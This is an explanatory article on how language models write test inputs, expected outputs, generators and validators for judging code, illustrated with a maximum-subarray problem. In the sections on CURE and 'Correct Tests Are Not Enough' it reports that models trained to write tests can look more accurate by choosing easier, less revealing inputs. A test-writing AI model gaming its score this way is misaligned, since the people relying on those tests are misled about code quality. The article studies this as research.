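# How language models generate tests for evaluating code

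## What is a test of a program, and why are good ones scarce?

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks whether the result is correct. Tests are the usual way to judge code from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. To measure how well a model programs, researchers give it a set of problems, run its answers on test inputs, and count the problems where every output is correct. Companies that train models use tests in much the same way to decide which programs to reward. Both uses require many tests, and there are too few, so language models now write tests as well.

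Code can be evaluated by running it or by comparing its text with a known solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued against comparing text because a problem usually has a huge number of correct programs, most of which look nothing like the known solution. When they scored their model's programs with BLEU, a measure of text overlap from machine translation, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

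### How a judge runs a program

Programming contests have the most developed form of testing by execution, and much of the research on model-written tests borrows it. A problem statement describes the task, sets the format and size limits of the input, and gives an example or two. The contestant submits a program, which the platform runs on a series of text inputs, comparing each printed answer with the expected output. On each input, the program must also stay within a memory limit and a time limit, often a second or two. The verdict is "accepted" only if the program passes on every input.

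Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that contestants see the examples but not the hidden tests used to judge their submissions. Those hidden tests are the official suite, and the platform's judgement of a submission is the official verdict.

A test case is a test input together with the expected output, or with a program that judges the output. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTS*, write it as a pair (a, c), where a is the input and c is a checker, a program that returns true or false for an output. A program y passes a suite of k test cases exactly when

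c₁(y(a₁)) and c₂(y(a₂)) and … and cₖ(y(aₖ))

are all true, and a run over the time limit counts as false. The "and" has two consequences. One failure is enough to reject a program, while any number of passes leaves open some input that nobody tried. And if a problem has a single right answer for each input, one mistaken expected output is enough to reject every correct program there is.

For most problems the checker only compares two pieces of text, but some problems have several right answers. *AutoCode* (2025), a paper on models as problem setters, gives the example of a task that asks for any valid path through a network. The checker has to verify the path itself, because matching it against one stored path would fail good programs. Li and colleagues put the share of problems that need a special checker at about a quarter of their dataset. The share was 25.4% in the dataset of He and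 colleagues, who had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write the checkers.

### One problem and two faulty programs

One exercise, *Maximum Subarray Sum*, can illustrate most of the ideas that follow. It comes from the CSES collection, and the version used here is a copy on the contest site of BJTU, a Chinese university. The program is given a list of up to 200,000 integers, each between −10⁹ and 10⁹, and has one second to print the largest sum of any non-empty run of consecutive elements. For the list −1, 3, −2, 5, 3, −5, 2, 2, the answer is 9, from the run 3, −2, 5, 3.

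A fast correct program goes through the list once and keeps two numbers, the largest sum of a run that ends at the current element and the best sum so far. At each new element x, the program either extends the old run or starts a new one at x, whichever gives the larger sum, and then updates the best sum. Even a full-size list takes only 200,000 steps.

Program Z is the same program, except that it starts the best sum at 0. It fails exactly when every number in the list is negative, because the correct answer is then the largest number, but Z prints 0. On −3, −1, −2, for example, it should print −1. If any number is zero or more, the correct answer is at least zero and the mistake does no harm. Z's text is nearly identical to that of a correct program, which is why judging code by its appearance is unreliable. Z would be correct for AtCoder's *Maximum Sum of a Contiguous Subarray*, a variant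 of the exercise that allows the empty run, with sum 0. It is wrong here only because the problem statement says "non-empty".

Program S tries every run. It takes each starting point in turn, extends the run one element at a time, and remembers the best total. The program is simple enough to leave little room for mistakes, and it prints the right answer for any list, given enough time. But a list of n elements has n(n+1)/2 runs, which is about 2×10¹⁰ for 200,000 elements. Trying them all would take about twenty seconds at a billion simple steps a second, and the time limit is one second. Programs of this kind are also too slow for AtCoder, where lists can be just as long, according to the editorial there. S finishes at once on a list of 100 elements, which has only 5,050 runs.

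These programs give the vocabulary something to hold on to:

- A candidate solution is a program of unknown correctness, usually one that a model wrote. Z and S are candidate solutions until somebody tests them properly.
- A reference solution is a program that people trust to be correct, usually because a human wrote it and a contest judge accepted it. The one-pass program could serve as one.
- A brute-force solution is a simple, slow program that tries every possibility. It is less likely to be wrong, but it is usable only on small inputs. S is one.
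- A test input kills a wrong program when it makes that program fail. The list −3, −1, −2 kills Z, and any full-size list kills S.
- A false acceptance happens when a wrong program passes the tests. Papers call it a false positive. A suite with no all-negative list falsely accepts Z.
- A false rejection happens when a correct program fails the tests, for instance because an expected output is wrong. Papers call it a false negative.

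### Finding inputs and knowing the right outputs

Whoever writes a test case has two jobs: to find an input worth trying, and to know what a correct program should print for it. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, divide a test into the input, the program, the output and the oracle. The oracle is whatever supplies the expected output for a test input, and it is usually the hard part. Their example is a function that tests for leap years. Suppose it returns "false" for 1900. To say whether that is right, one has to know from somewhere that a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it. For most programs the answer is much harder to come by, and testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. (Larger software also needs a setup, such as a database in a known state, which Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, count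 as a component of the test. A contest program that reads text and prints text needs almost none.)

Z and S show that the two jobs can be hard at different times. To kill Z, somebody has to think of a list containing only negative numbers. The expected output is then easy to work out, because it is the largest number in the list. Choosing inputs at random won't help much. If each number is equally likely to be negative or positive, a random list of eight is all negative once in 256 tries on average, and a random list of twenty about once in a million.

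The difficulty is reversed for S. A huge list will obviously slow it down, but nobody can work out the answer for 200,000 numbers by hand. S would run out of time whatever the expected output was, but the test case still needs the right answer because it must also pass fast correct programs and fail fast wrong ones. The natural way to get that answer is to run a fast correct program, which requires somebody to have already solved the problem.

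To produce an input of 200,000 numbers, a test writer, human or model, writes a generator, a program that prints test inputs, instead of typing the numbers out. Generators can have bugs, so a careful test writer adds a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules in the problem statement. For the running example, a validator would count the numbers and check that each lies within the limits.

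An oracle can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If someone used Z as the reference solution, the expected output for −3, −1, −2 would be 0, and the suite would accept Z and reject every correct program. Agreement with a reference program is only as reliable as the reference itself. Liang and colleagues distinguish this kind of evidence from the detection of a broken requirement.

### Why tests are scarce

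People wrote the tests for the early benchmarks by hand, and they wrote few for each problem. For MBPP, a set of 974 problems, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, asked crowdworkers who knew basic Python to write a short problem, a solution and three test cases. Some of the problems were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the number of squares in a rectangle without saying which squares. The researchers reviewed part of the set by hand and ended up with 426 verified problems. HumanEval, the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote every problem from scratch because their model had trained on much of GitHub, which already contains solutions to many existing problems. With three test cases, or even seven, every test could easily include a positive number, and none would catch Z.

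Contest platforms have far better tests but mostly keep them private. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of public test cases one of the main bottlenecks in building code datasets. In the first version of their paper, He and colleagues found that for 80% of problems the human-written tests were private and impossible to collect. AtCoder has released official tests in the past, and Codeforces, one of the largest platforms, shows its tests once a contest is over. But Codeforces cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters. A full-size list for the running example takes about two million characters, so the tests that would make S fail are cut off.

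Correct programs, by contrast, are easy to find. He et al. say that almost every online contest problem has some, because contestants' accepted submissions are public. Researchers therefore usually have a clear problem statement and many correct human solutions but hardly any tests, which explains much about the methods they tried first.

### AlphaCode and the mutated inputs

The best-known early attempt to fill the gap came with AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for writing contest programs. Li and colleagues built CodeContests, a dataset of more than 13,000 problems, to train and evaluate it. They made extra tests by mutation, which means making small random changes to existing test inputs, and used no language model to do so. The changes included flipping bits in binary inputs, raising or lowering integers, and swapping or altering characters in strings. They then ran 30 correct solutions on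 each new input and kept it only if all 30 printed the same output, which could serve as the expected output. For each problem, they stopped after 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time.

Li and colleagues distinguished two kinds of program that a lenient suite wrongly passes. A "false positive" is an incorrect program, such as Z. A "slow positive", such as S, gives correct answers but is too inefficient for the actual time and memory limits. A contest judge rejects both, so both are false acceptances, and later papers mostly count them together.

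To see how common these false positives were, the researchers picked 50 problems that a small version of their model had solved according to the tests, and checked one passing program for each by hand. With only the original tests, about 12 per problem, 62% of the programs were wrong. With the mutated inputs added, there were about 204 tests per problem, and the figure fell to 4%, or two programs out of 50. Mutation doesn't explain the whole drop, because the researchers had also removed problems whose tests were still inadequate. The same kind of check found 30% false positives in HumanEval and 60% in APPS, an older collection of 10,000 problems.

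The improved dataset still let many slow programs pass. Of the programs that passed, 46% were either wrong or too slow, and 42% were correct but too slow. (He and colleagues later cite the whole 46% as slow, a small overcount.) The method probably explains most of this, because raising or lowering the numbers in a list of eight can't turn it into a list of 200,000. Codeforces had cut off the long tests that could have served as a starting point.

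Mutation can also produce inputs that break the rules of the problem. The input file for the running example starts with the length of the list, which is 8. If mutation changes that 8 to a 9, the file is invalid because the list still has only eight numbers. Requiring 30 solutions to agree filters out some of these inputs but not all, and Wang and colleagues later named rule-breaking inputs as a main cause of wrong judgements in CodeContests.

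### Four sources of expected outputs

AlphaCode's method needed 30 correct programs for every problem. Methods that use language models need fewer, and some need none, so it helps to sort them by where the expected output comes from. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. By that standard, an independently written reference program is stronger evidence than agreement among programs from a single model, which may all reflect the same misunderstanding. Mughal and Bilal call this ordering a conceptual claim, since they did not measure error rates.

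| Source of the expected output | How it works | Correct code it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The model directly | The model writes the expected output along with the input | None |
| A reference solution | Run it on the input and record what it prints | At least one correct program, fast enough for the largest inputs |
| A majority vote of candidate solutions | Run many candidates and take the most common output | None known in advance, but more candidates must print the right output than any single wrong one |
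| A brute-force solution | Run a simple, slow program on small inputs | One program that is correct on small inputs, however slow on large ones |

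## Can a model write the input and the expected output itself?

The simplest way to get tests from a language model is to show it the problem statement and ask for inputs with their expected outputs, which doesn't require a correct program. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which asks for exactly five test cases and tells the model to solve each input itself. The prompt suggests edge cases, ties and boundary values that a subtly wrong program might fail. It also asks for compact inputs, since the model has to write each one out in full.

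### Why the output is the harder half

For *Maximum Subarray Sum*, a model can easily think of the all-negative list that Z fails on, because it is a common edge case with a simple answer. For most inputs, the answer takes more work to find. For −1, 3, −2, 5, 3, −5, 2, 2, the largest sums of a run ending at each element are −1, 3, 1, 6, 9, 4, 6, 8, and the answer is the largest of these, 9. A program computes them without error. A model that writes the answer directly has to either guess or get every step right in text, which means eight steps here and fifty for a list of fifty numbers. If it mistakenly writes 8, the last value in the sequence, the test will reject every correct program.

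On the other hand, a test writer needs the answer for only one input, which can be far easier than writing a program that works for all of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from a model they trained. The problem was to cut a list into three consecutive parts so that the sum of the parts' first elements is as small as possible. The model chose the list 2, 3, 4, 1, which is so short that it needed no general method. It worked out the sums for the three possible ways to cut the list as 9, 7 and 6, and wrote 6 as the expected output.

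In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined whether the input or the expected output is wrong more often. They had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write complete tests for problems from seven benchmarks, and traced each faulty test to its cause by hand. On HumanEval, 88.89% of the errors were wrong outputs and the rest were bad inputs. The share of wrong outputs was lowest on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, at 79.71%. These percentages may come from few faulty tests (88.89% is eight in nine), but wrong outputs were the majority of errors on all seven benchmarks.

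The shares don't show how often a test is faulty. To measure this, Huang and colleagues used a fixed set of 20 inputs per problem and asked only for the expected outputs. GPT-4.1-nano got 72.35% of the outputs right on HumanEval and 31.11% on LiveCodeBench.

### Nexus: discussing the output, then running a program

Nexus is also the name of the method that Huang and colleagues built in response. It takes the input as given and works only on the output, in three phases:

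1. The model drafts an expected output. Four differently instructed copies of the model then criticise the draft. One compares it with the wording of the problem, one looks for edge cases, one considers what the function is for, and one traces a likely algorithm step by step. A fifth copy merges their comments into a revised output.
2. The model writes a program for the problem, and Nexus runs it on the input to see whether it agrees with the revised output.
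3. If they disagree, the model sees the error and may correct the expected output. Nexus repeats this up to five times.

With GPT-4.1-mini, a somewhat stronger model, the share of correct outputs rose from about 80% to 93.69% on HumanEval and from about 45.5% to 56.71% on LiveCodeBench. The gains came from different phases. On HumanEval, discussion alone raised the share to 91.68%. On LiveCodeBench, discussion alone did not help (45.38%), but running a program and repairing the output raised the share to 54.05% without any discussion. A plausible explanation is that discussion catches careless mistakes on easy problems, but longer calculations require running a program.

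The program in the second phase is a candidate solution, so it may be wrong. If it is, the repair loop can change a correct output into a wrong one. The loop evidently helped more often than it hurt, but one wrong output is enough to spoil a suite. GPT-4.1-mini got all 20 outputs right for 27.44% of HumanEval problems when it wrote them directly, and for 65.85% with Nexus. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 4.67% and 16.82%.

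Huang and colleagues also report that tests with Nexus outputs caught 95.45% of a set of buggy HumanEval programs, while tests with directly written outputs caught 60.23%. That comparison counts only the tests whose outputs were correct. Someone without a correct program could not tell which tests those were, and would have to use the wrong ones too.

### CodeT: choosing a program with unreliable tests

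An older method tolerates wrong outputs, because it uses the tests to choose among programs and not to pass a verdict on each one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, wanted to pick the best of many programs from Codex, OpenAI's early code model, without any human-written tests. CodeT works as follows:

1. The model writes many programs for the problem, 100 of them in the HumanEval experiments.
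2. The same model writes the tests. The prompt shows the function with an empty body, then a comment about checking its correctness, then the word "assert", which in Python begins a line stating what must be true. The model completes the line with an input and an output. The researchers sampled 100 completions and kept up to five tests from each, so a problem could have 500.
3. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
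4. Each group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass. CodeT returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose the model writes ten programs. Four of them pass the same five tests, for a score of 4 × 5 = 20, and the other six pass the same three tests, for a score of 6 × 3 = 18. CodeT picks one of the four, although the other group is larger. It assumes that correct programs behave alike, that wrong programs rarely agree by chance because they fail in different ways, and that the model samples programs and tests independently of each other.

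Both assumptions fail when the model misreads the problem. Suppose the six programs in the example share a misreading, and the model has written one more test with the same mistake. The six now pass four tests, and their score of 6 × 4 = 24 beats the other four programs' 20. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by using the square root of the number of programs in the score, because they considered the number of tests passed better evidence than the number of programs that agree. The four programs then score 2 × 5 = 10 and the six score about 2.45 × 4 = 9.8, so the correct group narrowly wins.

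The square root did not help with a HumanEval problem that mirrors the running example by asking for the minimum sum of a non-empty run. A wrong group of 16 programs that passed 102 tests outscored a correct group of seven that passed 96. An example program from the wrong group starts a new run whenever the running total is negative, which works for finding a maximum but not a minimum. On the list −1, −2 it returns −2, although the answer is −3. The example from the correct group tries every run, as S does.

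On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, one of the weaker Codex models wrote at least one correct program, but none of them was in CodeT's top group. The researchers examined these cases by hand and attributed about 20% to ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases and missing import lines, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem. CodeT still raised the share of HumanEval problems that the strongest Codex model solved with its first choice from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the much harder CodeContests problems, the share rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

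Recent papers still use CodeT as a baseline, for example *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026). *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the agreement between programs and tests to throw out bad tests rather than to choose programs.

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses programs and tests to correct each other. It first has the model solve each input several times, and keeps the input only if most of the answers agree. It then rewrites programs that fail a widely passed test and replaces tests that only a few programs pass. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3% without any training or trusted code. However, Hu and colleagues note that inputs aimed at a likely mistake also tend to have answers that are harder to work out, so the agreement filter discards some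 of the most useful inputs.

### Training models to write tests

Another approach is to train the model to write better tests, usually by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The result depends on how the program scores the attempts.

CURE, the method of Wang, Yang and colleagues, trains a single model to write both programs and tests. Like CodeT, it uses tests to rank programs: the program that passes the most tests wins. The researchers worked out when this ranking is reliable. Let p be the chance that a generated test is correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. On a single test, then, the correct program gains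 a point on a wrong one with probability p(1 − a), and loses a point with probability (1 − p)b. Its average lead per test is

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

If μ is above zero and the tests are independent, the correct program is almost certain to rank higher given enough tests. For example, if p = 0.5, a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, half the tests are wrong, but μ is 0.25 and the ranking still works. A contest-style verdict is much stricter because a correct program has to pass every test. If each of five tests has an even chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is only 1 in 32.

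CURE's score for a test estimates μ. For each training problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs the programs on these tests and on a set of trusted ones. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests. A generated test that every correct program passes earns one point for each wrong program it kills. A generated test that fails a correct program loses one point for each wrong program that passes it. Suppose 4 of the 16 programs are correct and 12 are wrong:

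- A test that passes the four and kills nine of the twelve scores 9.
- A test that all 16 programs pass scores 0, because it is correct but useless.
- A test with a wrong output that fails the four and passes five of the twelve scores −5.

The training used about 4,500 problems from CodeContests. It raised the share of correct tests from the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 35.7% to 81.4% on LiveCodeBench, and from 20.7% to 82.3% on a sample of Codeforces problems. The model also got better at picking the best of its own programs. With 16 programs and 16 tests for each Codeforces problem, its pick was correct 25.9% of the time, up from 12.5%.

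On Codeforces, the model gave the right output 82.3% of the time, even though the same model solved only 12.1% of those problems in one attempt. The prompt may explain the difference. It advises the model to start from an input it can handle reliably and to design a new one if it is unsure of the output, so the model can raise its accuracy by choosing easier inputs.

Wang, Yang and colleagues saw this danger and tried a simpler score, which gave a test one point if every correct program passed it and zero otherwise. Under the simpler score, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests, compared with 36.5% under the full score. They also passed more of the wrong tests, 14.7% compared with 9.1%.

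CURE needs trusted tests for training but no trusted programs. *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) presents UTRL, a method that instead needs a correct program for each training problem but no tests. UTRL trains two models against each other. One is rewarded for writing tests that expose faults in the other's programs, and the other for writing programs that pass those tests. According to the project page, Qwen3-4B trained this way writes better tests than the much larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

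A model trained to write tests needs no correct code when someone uses it, but according to the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, both methods still depend on trusted material during training. Such material is limited. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), which trains a model first to write correct tests and then to write tests that expose bugs, started from 10,605 problems with at least 50 tests each. Only 6,318 of those problems had a submitted solution that passed all the tests.

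### Do correct tests catch faults?

Several research groups have noticed that a correct test isn't always useful. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) trains models on inputs that make deliberately corrupted programs fail. *ATGen* (2025) reports an "attack rate", which counts a test only if its output is correct and a buggy program fails it. Liang, Gan and colleagues, in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, separate the quality of the inputs from that of the expected outputs more fully. They count how many wrong programs a suite's inputs could catch with correct expected outputs, and how many the suite catches with the outputs the model wrote. They call the step from the first count to the second "oracle conversion".

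For example, the input −3, −1, −2 can kill Z, but not if the model writes 0 as the expected output, because Z prints 0 too. The researchers call the first number "input kill" and the second "full kill", and count each wrong program once per suite. Suppose one test could kill programs A and B, another could kill B and C, and only the first has a correct output. Input kill is then three programs, and full kill is two.

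Liang, Gan and colleagues used 704 contest problems, each with five to eight trusted programs and 5 to 19 wrong ones. They left out problems with several right answers. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote five tests per problem, and trusted programs scored its outputs during training. All the trained versions earned points for valid inputs and correct tests. Some also earned points for full kills, or for both full kills and input kills. The results are for 142 problems outside the training set, and the trained versions' results are averages of three training runs.

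| Version of the model | Correct tests | Input kill | Full kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.59% | 24.06% | 12.23% |
| No points for kills, 50 updates | 47.04% | 21.60% | 14.36% |
| Points for full kills, 50 updates | 45.59% | 23.59% | 14.19% |
| Points for full and input kills, 50 updates | 40.66% | 24.43% | 13.67% |
| Points for full and input kills, 75 updates | 42.54% | 25.27% | 14.15% |

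The untrained model lost about half of its possible kills to wrong outputs. Training raised the share of correct tests by 12 to 18 points, but raised the full kill rate by only about two points. In all three training runs, the version that received no reward for kills wrote the most correct tests but chose less revealing inputs than the untrained model. It still had the highest full kill rate by a small margin, so avoiding hard inputs did not hurt its overall result.

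To find out whether that version had become better at working out outputs or was choosing easier inputs, the researchers had each 50-update version write its usual inputs for 64 training problems. They then froze the inputs and had every version fill in the outputs for all of them. The three versions averaged about 63% correct outputs on inputs from the version without kill rewards, and just under 60% on inputs from the version rewarded for full kills. On identical inputs, the version rewarded for full kills was slightly more accurate, by 1.18 points, so its lower score on its own tests came from harder inputs. A model trained to write tests can therefore look more accurate just by choosing easier inputs, and you can't tell this from the share of correct tests alone.

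The correct output was hardest to predict for the inputs that could expose the most wrong programs. Over its three 50-update runs, the version with both kinds of kill reward produced 27 inputs that could each kill more than half of a problem's wrong programs, and it got the output right for three of them. These numbers are small. The researchers had also already used the 142 problems to decide how long to train, so the absolute scores for the 75-update version may be slightly inflated.

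A stronger model can lose much less at this step. Liang, Gan and colleagues gave the same task to a model labelled GPT-5.6-sol, through a third-party service whose underlying model they could not confirm. It wrote 76.20% of its tests correctly and turned 95.80% of its possible kills into real ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 52.13%, hardly more than the untrained Qwen model, so some large models still have this problem. The GPT model was limited mainly by its inputs. Even with perfect outputs, its five inputs per problem could have killed only 40.17% of the wrong programs.

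### Writing a program when the answer is uncertain

If a model is poor at calculating outputs in text, it can write code to calculate them. *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model first writes 20 programs to solve the problem and runs them on the test input. If at least 80% of the outputs agree, the method accepts the most common one (a later section covers such votes in detail). If fewer agree, the model writes ten new programs that only have to work for that input, and the method accepts their most common output.

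A program can be wrong in general and still right for one input. One problem asks for the Eulerian number a(n, m), and the correct output for the test input n = 0, m = 10 is 0. The most common output from the ordinary programs was 1, because they used a wrong formula. The programs written for this input used another wrong formula, but they treated n = 0 as a special case and printed 0. Programs written for a specific input can also do worse than ordinary ones. When the task was to divide 10 by −2 and round down, the ordinary programs agreed on the right answer, but the programs written for that input added a stray minus sign.

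The researchers tested the method by having it rank five candidate programs per problem, using tests with the same inputs but expected outputs from different sources. They checked how often the top-ranked program was correct.

| Source of the outputs | HumanEval problems | MBPP problems | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in text and writes the output | 42.5% | 42.0% | $0.060 |
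| Vote of 20 ordinary programs | 59.8% | 59.8% | $0.058 |
| Vote, with special programs below 80% agreement | 62.5% | 61.6% | $0.065 |
| Special programs for every input | 63.1% | 58.5% | $0.077 |

The special programs add two or three points to the ordinary vote. Most of the improvement over direct writing, about 17 points, comes from running code. The ordinary vote also takes slightly less compute than reasoning in text. Stronger models would probably gain less from running code, since they make fewer mistakes when they write outputs directly.

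## How do models produce large inputs that obey the problem's rules?

Code also helps models produce the other half of a test case, the input. A model that writes its inputs out directly can only produce short ones. A full-size list for *Maximum Subarray Sum* is too long to write this way, and so, according to Wang and colleagues, is a graph with a million vertices. In practice, models write much shorter inputs than these. For *rStar-Coder* (2025), a Microsoft dataset of 418,000 contest problems, researchers had GPT-4o write inputs directly for a sample of 1,000 problems. Most of the inputs had sizes between 1 and 100, and none exceeded 1,000. Program S, which tries every run, has only about half a million runs to try on a list of 1,000 numbers, so it would easily finish within a second.

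Li, Fu and colleagues (2023) used such inputs in *TACO*, a dataset of 26,443 problems. GPT-4 wrote the inputs, and the researchers kept each one only if 30 verified correct solutions gave the same output. They repeated this to reach at least 200 tests per problem, because AlphaCode's false positives had fallen to 4% with about that many. The 1,000 evaluation problems average 202.3 tests, but the training problems average only 51.6. Having many tests doesn't help if they are all too small, since S passes 200 short lists as easily as one.

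### Why an illegal input rejects correct programs

A typed input may also break the problem's rules. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with topological sorting. The program reads a list of arrows between numbered points and must print the points in an order where every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one. Under the problem's rules, the arrows can't form a cycle, because then no such order would exist.

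Suppose a test breaks this promise with three points and the arrows 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1. One standard algorithm repeatedly prints a point that no remaining arrow leads to, so it prints nothing here because every point has an arrow leading to it. Another follows the arrows from point 1 until it reaches a point it has already visited, and prints 1, 2, 3. Both programs are correct on every legal input. But if the test stores one program's output as the expected answer, it rejects the other, and a checker that verifies the order rejects both.

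Some illegal inputs get through even when 30 correct solutions must agree on the output. If 5% of correct programs behave differently from the rest on an illegal input, 30 programs picked at random will still all agree about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), and the resulting test will reject 5% of correct programs. A suite with many such tests can reject nearly all correct programs. Wang and colleagues found more than 4,000 problems in CodeContests, AlphaCode's dataset, where the tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions. They attributed this to illegal inputs and to missing checkers for problems with several right answers.

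### The two programs behind CodeContests+

The usual remedy is to have the model write a generator and a validator. For the topological sort, the generator can put the points in a random order and draw arrows only forwards, which rules out cycles at any size. Wang and colleagues built CodeContests+ with two "agents", language models that revise their code after seeing what happens when it runs. The system works as follows:

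1. The first agent reads the problem statement, lists the rules for the input, and considers what mistakes contestants might make. It then writes a generator that takes settings on the command line, such as the length of the list.
2. The same agent writes about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings, from small inputs to large ones, including special cases.
3. The second agent reads the statement and writes a validator. If an input breaks a rule, the validator reports which rule and, where possible, on which line.
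4. The system runs the validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement. These are legal, so if the validator rejects one, the second agent sees the error message and corrects the validator.
5. The system runs the commands and passes every input to the validator. The first agent sees any errors and revises the generator or the commands, until all the inputs pass.

For *Maximum Subarray Sum*, the generator might have one setting for the length of the list and another for the kind of numbers in it. A one-line command to generate 200,000 random numbers would kill S, and another to generate eight negative numbers would kill Z, the program that fails on all-negative lists.

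A generator that makes random choices starts from a seed, a number that determines all those choices. The system computes the seed from the text of the command, and the agent is not allowed to change it, so the same command always produces the same input. Adding a meaningless label to the end of the command changes the seed but none of the settings, which gives another input of the same kind. The generators also have to use the random numbers in testlib, Codeforces' library for problem setters, because the same seed gives the same numbers on every computer. The researchers ran each command one to five times, producing suites that average 25 to 98 tests per problem.

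Later systems also use generator programs to produce the inputs. In *CodeContests-O* (2026), the model improves an existing generator and writes new commands for it, and the prompt forbids the model from writing the inputs directly. *Solvita* (2026) also pairs a generator with a validator, and runs the generator many times with different seeds.

Wang and colleagues also ran their validators on the 1.18 million tests that AlphaCode's researchers had made by mutation for CodeContests, and only 0.79 million (67.1%) passed. All the ready-made tests in CodeContests+ pass because the system requires them to. Errors in the validators can make the 67.1% figure too high if they fail to check a rule and accept illegal inputs, or too low if they reject inputs over a harmless extra space.

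Sung, Aditi and colleagues (2025) provided an independent check in *LogiCase*, with handwritten formal grammars that describe the legal inputs of 1,500 CodeContests problems. On the problems they set aside for evaluation, an average of 77.95% of a problem's mutated tests were legal according to the grammars, and only 30.26% of the problems had no illegal mutated tests. This average and the earlier figure come from different sets of problems, but together they suggest that between a fifth and a third of mutated tests break the rules.

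### The overlooked rule

Sample inputs can show that a validator is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. All the samples are legal, so a validator that accepts every file would pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to detect when the agent has missed a rule, and that a small number of illegal inputs therefore remain.

The paper's own demonstration, a validator for *Color the Map Extreme*, has this problem. The input describes countries on a map as polygons, and the problem statement allows at most 35 maps per file. The validator checks the number of countries on each map and the number of corners of each country, but not the number of maps. It would accept a file with thousands of maps, which could push a correct program over the time limit.

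The same validator has a subtler mistake. Two countries may not overlap, so the validator checks whether a corner of one lies strictly inside the other and whether their borders cross. Neither happens when two identical countries lie exactly on top of each other, so the validator accepts them. Here the agent knew the rule but got the geometry wrong, and legal samples cannot reveal that mistake either.

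Finding such errors requires testing the validator on inputs it should reject. *AutoCode* has the model write 10 legal inputs and 30 illegal ones that a small change would make legal. The model also writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most of these 40 inputs correctly.

One pair of probes comes from a problem in which the program must find two perpendicular line segments in a box of width X and height Y. Each segment must be at least K long and have whole-number coordinates, and the statement guarantees that a solution exists. The input 4, 4, 5 is legal because the diagonals of a 4×4 box are about 5.66 long. The input 4, 4, 6 is illegal because no segment of length 6 fits. Both inputs keep every number within its permitted range, so a validator that checks only the ranges would accept both and lose a point on the second.

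Probes can expose an overlooked rule only if the model thinks of that rule when it writes them. Choosing among three validators helps only if at least one of them enforces that rule. The model also decides which probes count as legal, so if it misreads the problem statement, the error can affect the probes and all three validators.

Using probes to choose the validator has a small measured benefit. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, with GPT-5 writing the programs, the tests rejected 1.2% of correct submissions with this selection and 1.3% without it. Both figures have a margin of 0.3 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers say the selection mainly helps weaker models avoid logical errors.

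*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to repair a validator rather than to choose one. The model tests the validator with illegal inputs, which it should reject, and unusual legal ones, such as an input of size 1, which it should accept. Whenever the validator misjudges an input, the model patches it. This can correct a mistake that all three of *AutoCode*'s validators might share, but only if the model comes up with an input that exposes the mistake.

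Some rules are also hard to check even when the model knows about them. For example, a statement may guarantee that a graph has a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point exactly once, and the validator has to solve a difficult problem to confirm this. Shi and colleagues had experts write or fix the validator or the checker in such cases, which made up less than 5% of the total. People also reviewed every validator that the system had changed. Experienced contestants then examined 600 of the finished tests and found them all legal. This is good evidence that combining the model with human review works, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done alone.

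As recently as August 2026, Zhang, Yan and colleagues wrote in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* that it is difficult to guarantee that a model-written validator is complete. They use validators but assume some bad tests will get through, so in training they give a program a little credit for passing only some of its tests.

### Adjustable sizes and grammars

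*rStar-Coder* uses a simpler version of the generator. For each problem, GPT-4o writes two Python functions, one to generate inputs and one to validate them. The generating function takes only size settings, such as the length of a list or the height and width of a grid. It can call CYaRon, a library for making random contest data. The system then tries the sizes 1 to 9 and the powers of ten up to 100,000, and keeps the inputs that the validating function accepts.

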